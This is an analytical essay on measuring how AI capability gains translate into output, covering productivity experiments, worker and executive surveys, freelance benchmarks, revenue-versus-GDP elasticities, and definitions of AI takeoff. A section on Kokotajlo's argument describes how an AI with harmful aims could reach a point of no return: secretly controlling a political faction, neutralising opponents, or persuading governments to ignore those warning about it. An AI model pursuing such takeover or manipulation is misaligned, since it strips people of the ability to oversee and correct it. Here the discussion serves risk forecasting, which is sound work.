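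Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, finds speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. Assuming deliberately high speedups for the missing work raises the overall figure to about 20%.

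The bias gets worse as AI improves, because the more people value AI, the fewer will agree to work without it. An experiment of this kind could therefore show a constant effect while the true effect was growing quickly, which makes it seriously flawed as a way to measure how output responds to capability.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgment of their own work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI made their work 3 times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. When the value question was worded the same way for each date, respondents put the increase at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

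The theory predicts a gap between speed and value. In a note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) uses the same formula as Cunningham to convert faster coding into total research output. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI triples coding speed, output rises 1.6-fold at a σ of 0.5 and doubles at a σ of 2.

Even the answers about value may have been too high. METR's employees, who know about the first experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

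The rise from 1.3 to 2 is 54% in a year. The ECI rises by 14 points a year, so that is about 3% per point, at least three times Merali's figure. Part of the difference may be real, since Merali tested older models without agents. But respondents estimated the March 2025 value a year later, and if they remembered it as lower than it was, the true rise was smaller.

Measuring output in lines of code would give a much bigger number. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But the value of code doesn't rise in proportion to its volume, especially if much of it is work that nobody would have done by hand. For the same reason, Epoch AI treats its estimates of the time engineers save with AI as an upper bound on the gain.

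### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what AI could sell. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, more than 16 times as high.

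Time horizons grew at a similar pace. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in 2025, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours, about 12 times as long, and estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. They used new, harder tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The choice of tasks can also affect the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

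If capability means the time horizon and output means the share of acceptable projects, the elasticity over this period was about 1.1, close to proportional. It can't stay that high as the time horizon keeps growing, because the share can rise at most another 2.4-fold before it reaches 100%. If the time horizon grows another twelvefold, the elasticity over that period will be at most 0.36, even if AI then completes every project acceptably.

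The value to a client also doesn't rise in proportion to the share of projects that AI completes acceptably. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, AI costs almost nothing to run, and checking the AI's result costs the client $20. The client can try AI first and hire the freelancer if the result isn't good enough.

| Share of projects AI completes acceptably | Average saving on fees | Saving after the cost of checking |
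|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5 | −$15 |
| 21% | $42 | $22 |
| 41.3% | $83 | $63 |

At a 2.5% success rate, the client is better off not using AI. The middle row shows roughly the success rate that two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, achieved in Anthropic's comparison. Fable 5.2's success rate is roughly double that, but the client saves nearly three times as much. AI could therefore improve for years with no effect on this kind of work and then have a large effect within months.

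Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. METR chooses clearly specified tasks that a computer can score, and compares AI with skilled people who are new to the project. An employee usually has to deal with colleagues and know things that nobody has written down.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons estimated from benchmark scores differ enormously from figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. For September 2026, the benchmark-based estimate at an 80% success rate is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

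Part of that gap probably comes from Naam's benchmark figure, which he derived from ECI scores. METR measured a horizon of 27 hours two months later, but that is for a 50% success rate, and a model's horizon at 80% is always shorter. When Naam compares the same models with each other, the gap shrinks to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

A constant gap wouldn't affect the elasticity, because both horizons would grow at the same rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, benchmark scores will increasingly overstate how fast AI is becoming useful at work, and an elasticity estimated from past scores will be too high.

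### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 5,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. They apparently expected to need slightly less labor, since output would rise less than productivity.

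This and technical workers' claims that AI has doubled the value of their work could both be roughly right, though they seem to conflict. If technical staff make up 5% of a firm's payroll and become 1.4 times as productive, the firm gains about 2%. An executive could easily miss that among normal fluctuations in the business. The gain would be even smaller if the rest of the firm couldn't use the extra work.

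The executives' forecast implies a very low elasticity. If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will gain 42 points in three years, so each point would add about 0.03% to productivity. But the executives may be wrong. Most had seen no effect so far, and an effect that appears only once AI passes some level of reliability would be hard to foresee from experience.

### Two elasticities for the same year

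For the same rise in AI capability, measured growth in output differs greatly depending on whether the measure is one firm's revenue or a country's GDP. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, which is about a twelvefold increase. Comparing this with GDP requires several assumptions, but if AI raised US GDP by 1% over the same year, the proportional increase in GDP would be far smaller.

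- The ECI rose by 14 points, its average yearly gain since September 2024. This is a trend and not a measurement for these two quarters.
- Capability is the exponential of the ECI, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues.
- Better models caused all the growth in Anthropic's revenue.
- Better models caused the whole 1% rise in GDP. The 1% is invented for the example, and official statistics don't show how much AI added.
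- Revenue and GDP respond to better models immediately.

Because capability is the exponential of the index, the elasticity is the change in the logarithm of output divided by the change in the ECI:

- for Anthropic's revenue, ln(17 ÷ 1.4) ÷ 14 = 2.50 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.18
- for GDP, ln(1.01) ÷ 14 = 0.00995 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.0007

The first elasticity is about 250 times the second. Different assumptions about the ECI would change both elasticities but not their ratio. For example, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads a trend of 29 points a year from a METR graph of Anthropic's models, though the graph may use a different scale from Epoch AI's. At that rate, the elasticities fall to 0.09 and 0.0003, and the first is still about 250 times the second.

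The next table puts the other evidence on the same footing. Except where it shows otherwise, it assumes a 14-point rise in the ECI.

| Kind of output | Change | Rise in ECI | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short office tasks per hour | +9% in a year | 8 to 14 points | 0.6% to 1% |
| Value of technical workers' output, by their own estimate | from 1.3 to 2 times the level without AI | 14 points | 3% |
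| Freelance projects that AI completes acceptably | from 2.5% to 41.3% | 14 points | 22% |
| Anthropic's revenue | 12-fold | 14 points | 20% |
| Firms' productivity, as executives forecast it | +1.4% in three years | 42 points | 0.03% |
| US GDP, invented figure | +1% | 14 points | 0.07% |

The largest proportional increases came from activities that started from almost nothing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $15.6 billion, or about $62 billion at an annual rate. This multiplied the company's sales by 12 but equals only 0.2% of US GDP. Even that overstates the contribution to GDP, because Anthropic has customers abroad and won some of its business from rivals. The hypothetical 1% of GDP would be about $310 billion, five times as much.

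Anthropic's revenue growth is also unusual among AI firms. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI firms' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, which gives an elasticity of 0.08 for the same rise in the ECI. And a firm can sell more without improving its models, for instance if it gets more chips to run them on or customers find new uses for them.

When capability is measured by time horizon, Anthropic's revenue roughly fits the proportionality shortcut over a year, but not from quarter to quarter. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. Revenue grew twelvefold, so the elasticity is 1.1. Fortune reports that revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. If the time horizon grew at a steady pace, the elasticity was 1.5 in the second quarter and 0.7 in the third. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tenfold growth in the time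 horizon doesn't mean that difficulty rose in equal steps.

### The data that would be needed

None of this evidence measures how much GDP rises because AI systems become more capable. Merali randomly varied the model, which is the right kind of experiment, but studied individuals doing half-hour tasks. METR's experiments compare work with and without AI, and the models changed during the second one. Revenue and survey answers also reflect other changes in the same year.

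Cunningham and colleagues ask for linked records of AI use and output, which a single firm could start collecting. An insurer, for example, could record which claims its staff process with AI, which model they use, how many claims it settles, and at what cost. It would have to keep these records through several generations of models, since a single comparison can't show whether AI's effect on output is growing or shrinking.

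Records alone wouldn't be enough, because firms that adopt a new model early probably differ from those that wait. The insurer could address this by giving the new model to randomly chosen offices a few months before the others. That would show how much the model adds to the insurer's own output. Finding out whether the gain came at the expense of competitors would require the same data for the whole insurance industry.

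## What would a value-based measure miss?

Even perfect data on AI use and output would reveal little about abilities that nobody pays for, or about models that their developers don't sell. This matters because people also use economic growth to judge how close advanced AI is and how suddenly it might arrive. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that growth is a poor guide to both. He objected, for example, to a definition of "slow takeoff" based on GDP.

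### Takeoff measured by GDP

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries and fast if it takes minutes to days. But the research group AI Impacts points out that it is usually unclear what has to happen before a takeoff counts as complete.

Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of a slow takeoff uses world output, which statisticians already measure. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes more than 23 years. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, with AI able to make the economy grow by 50% a year arriving some years before AI able to double it in one. He also considered GDP a good indicator of other effects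 of AI, including military advantages.

The definition doesn't track how smoothly AI improves. The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part starts so small that it hardly affects the total until shortly before it dominates.

A reply to the post calculates when total output would first double within a year if AI could replace people perfectly, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, that doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do. Over the next year, AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, and the total doubles. The table extends this to other growth rates, with human output fixed.

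| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, as a share of human output | Rise in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 4-fold | 50% | 50% |
| 8-fold | 17% | 17% |

If AI output triples each year, a little growth in human output is enough to raise the 98% to a doubling, so the line between slow and fast takeoff is near threefold growth. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. If AI output grew eightfold every year until it dominated the economy, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition even though the growth rate of AI output never changed. This isn't a forecast, since revenue differs from output and AI can't yet replace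 people perfectly.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters want to know the date of the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come well before any visible disaster, for example when a developer finishes training a dangerous system.

Some AI capabilities would make the world economy grow faster, and some would lead to a point of no return, each after a delay. Unless both the capabilities and the delays are closely matched, the two events could come years apart, in either order. Kokotajlo thinks anyone who expects them to coincide has to show why.

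He lists several ways in which the point of no return could come first. AI has to be cheaper than people to automate ordinary jobs, but a single system costing $1 million a day might be enough to secretly control a political faction. That is $365 million a year, or about 0.0004% of world GDP. Takeovers can also be quicker than economic change, since new products need designs, tests and factories. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with harmful aims might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade governments to keep ignoring the people who warn about it.

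Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI secret and off the market. And destruction may be easier than growth. Kokotajlo writes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could make the world economy grow noticeably faster (something like 9% a year).

His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and world economic growth picked up substantially only around 1850. Anyone tracking world output would have noticed a change only long after the conquered peoples could have done much to resist.

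Christiano objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population, a rough guide to output at the time, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought, but maintained that the point of no return had passed by the time an observer could have recognised the faster growth.

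Kokotajlo also wants to define slow takeoff differently. He would ask whether smaller failures before the point of no return gave people a chance to learn, whether many people were worried by then, and whether several projects had advanced AI of different kinds. He would also ask how strange and fast-changing the world had become.

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, so GDP doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That makes takeoff slow by Christiano's definition, although it is fast by Kokotajlo's. Measuring the value AI would have under full adoption wouldn't help much, because few employers could profit from using the system at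 that price.

### Would faster growth come first?

*Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that growth might not speed up before AI can cause a point of no return. Faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human work. Kokotajlo suggests 30%, and thinks AI that could do so much might also be able to cause a point of no return. This is his reply to the objection that at least some extra growth should come first, since there are far more ways to be economically useful than to take over the world.

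Kokotajlo's case depends heavily on slow adoption or on dangerous abilities arriving early. In the task model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited AI labor that can do 30% of tasks doubles output, and even 10% raises it by 23%. If firms adopted AI quickly, growth would be visible well before AI could do 30% of tasks.

Christiano disputes that adoption will be slow. In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reports Christiano's view that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Firms could then use each generation of AI, and speed up the economy, before a substantially better one arrives. Kokotajlo found this argument helpful but didn't change his position much.

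In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett supports Kokotajlo with an argument much like the productivity J-curve. Barnett quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer may at first reduce output and employment. This is a good reason to expect GDP to respond late, but it has no bearing on whether dangerous abilities come early.

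Law could cause a longer delay. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses the view that governments will stop AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. Very capable AI tools could then exist without making everyone rich. A commenter there suggests asking which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. Employment by occupation would have shown this much more clearly than GDP.

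There is also a danger of explaining away every disappointing growth figure. If AI had already transformed most work, firms would be producing much more, or the same amount with far fewer hours of labor. After a few years, even imperfect productivity statistics should show this. The absence of such a change is fair evidence that the transformation hasn't happened yet, but much weaker evidence about what existing systems could do if used for non-commercial purposes.

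Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI companies is a significantly better guide than GDP. Share prices respond to expected profits, so they can rise years before output does. But investors have little reason to pay for an ability that a company will never sell.

### Abilities with little market value

A value-based measure would miss the ability to find weaknesses in encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public, so it is hard to tell how serious the weaknesses are. Customers have nothing to buy because both companies are withholding their methods.

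Economic statistics would be a poor measure of the consequences. If criminals used a weakness of this kind to steal $1 billion, GDP wouldn't fall by $1 billion, because theft transfers money without changing what the economy produces. If firms then spent $1 billion on new security software, that spending would count as investment, although it only restored the protection they had before. Users' willingness to pay would be a better measure in principle, since governments might pay a great deal to obtain or prevent such an attack, but nobody can observe how much they would pay.

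Some scientific results have little market value. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. The result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid efficiently, but the proofs show that finding the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

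Lance Fortnow, who works on the theory of computation, called it the most important result in his field so far this year. But it rules out a fast method rather than providing one, and anyone can read the proofs for free. It may still become valuable. Number theory had few commercial uses until cryptographers built encryption on it in the 1970s. A measure based on this year's output can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet.

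If broad capability (C2) means economic value, the split between narrow capability (C1) and C2 omits abilities such as breaking encryption and proving theorems about permanents. These abilities don't directly improve AI algorithms, and they add little to output. A modeller could add a third number for them, but it wouldn't change the growth forecast.

### Models that few people can use

A developer can also choose not to sell a commercially useful model widely. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had measured the model with its own version of the ECI, whose scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. According to *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year on this scale. The trend from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, including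 Mythos Preview, was 28.8 points a year. Starting the new trend one model later, at Opus 4.6, raises it to 67.4 points a year, but that figure depends mostly on a single jump.

Revenue from the general public couldn't have shown this jump, because the public couldn't buy the model. Economic statistics would also miss most of the difference when a company uses a better model internally. National accounts generally value in-house research at cost, so a model that does better research for the same money adds nothing extra to GDP at first.

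Internal use of a model can still affect later models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model may already be helping Anthropic's staff build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. For this reason, METR researchers found it useful to know when each model became available to most employees, including models Anthropic never released.

### A speed-up on well-specified tasks

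METR collected those dates for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which may describe a narrow acceleration while it is happening. After spending eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a factor near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised the researchers.

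The benchmark part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of scale. Brinsa explains that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the overall judgment.

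METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and subjectively estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. An estimate that could be 1.1 or 2.9 is a weak basis for that extrapolation. Faster progress also doesn't imply that the acceleration would sustain itself with staff and compute held fixed, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

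Output could easily keep growing at its old rate during such a speed-up. Suppose AI models used to gain 15 index points a year and each point raised GDP by 0.06%, so AI added 0.9% a year. If models now gain 30 points a year but each point raises GDP by only 0.03%, AI still adds 0.9%. The effect per point could halve because the new gains are concentrated in mathematics and programming, or because other work now limits output. GDP would also keep growing at its old rate for a time if firms needed a year or two to adopt the better models.

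Much of the gain disappears even within the laboratory. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Researchers still have to wait for training runs, and ten quick experiments may all fail. The polls are very loose evidence, but the same loss could occur in any firm where AI speeds up only some steps.

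Todd's figures show revenue growth speeding up, but this is partly because a faster-growing company is earning a larger share of the total. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If one firm has revenue of $10 billion that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has $1 billion that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither firm's growth rate changes.

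### How narrow progress could spread

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration in AI progress could eventually spread to tasks whose results are harder to check, which matter more to the wider economy. How soon this happens depends on why AI is weaker at those tasks.

If AI can't do a task because data is scarce, better algorithms could help directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Ho and co-authors that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as giving the model more data. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 records of a rare kind of claim, and current methods need a million. If the number needed falls by nine tenths every year, AI can handle these claims after two years. If research goes twice as fast, it takes one year. In both cases, the insurer's output doesn't change until the method works, so a measure based on economic value would miss the earlier progress.

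Some narrow progress will probably stop before it spreads to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can easily check results, such as running existing models more efficiently, and less with designing new model architectures. The easier improvements can be limited. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Growth might therefore speed up and then stall until AI also helps with the harder parts.

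Progress in one field can also help fund progress in another, because an AI firm that earns more from programming tools can pay for data from medicine or law. Cunningham and colleagues note that this could accelerate capabilities even without a substantial effect on GDP.

### Forecasting growth and judging risk

A value-based measure gives little weight to abilities without economic effects. This suits a finance ministry that wants to predict tax revenue, which can safely ignore a proof about permanents, as well as an unreleased model until that model affects what people produce or spend. But people who judge risk need to know what a system could do before anyone uses it, including things its developer would never sell.

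Anthropic's own risk assessment uses a threshold for how much AI speeds up research, regardless of output. In its August 2026 risk report, the company described this speed-up as significant but less than twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

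A threshold based on test results can give false alarms, because models can improve quickly on tests without becoming dangerous. A threshold based on GDP would probably give fewer, but it would also trigger later. If Kokotajlo is right that the point of no return may come before GDP growth speeds up, waiting for it could do far more harm than a false alarm that delays some models by a few months.
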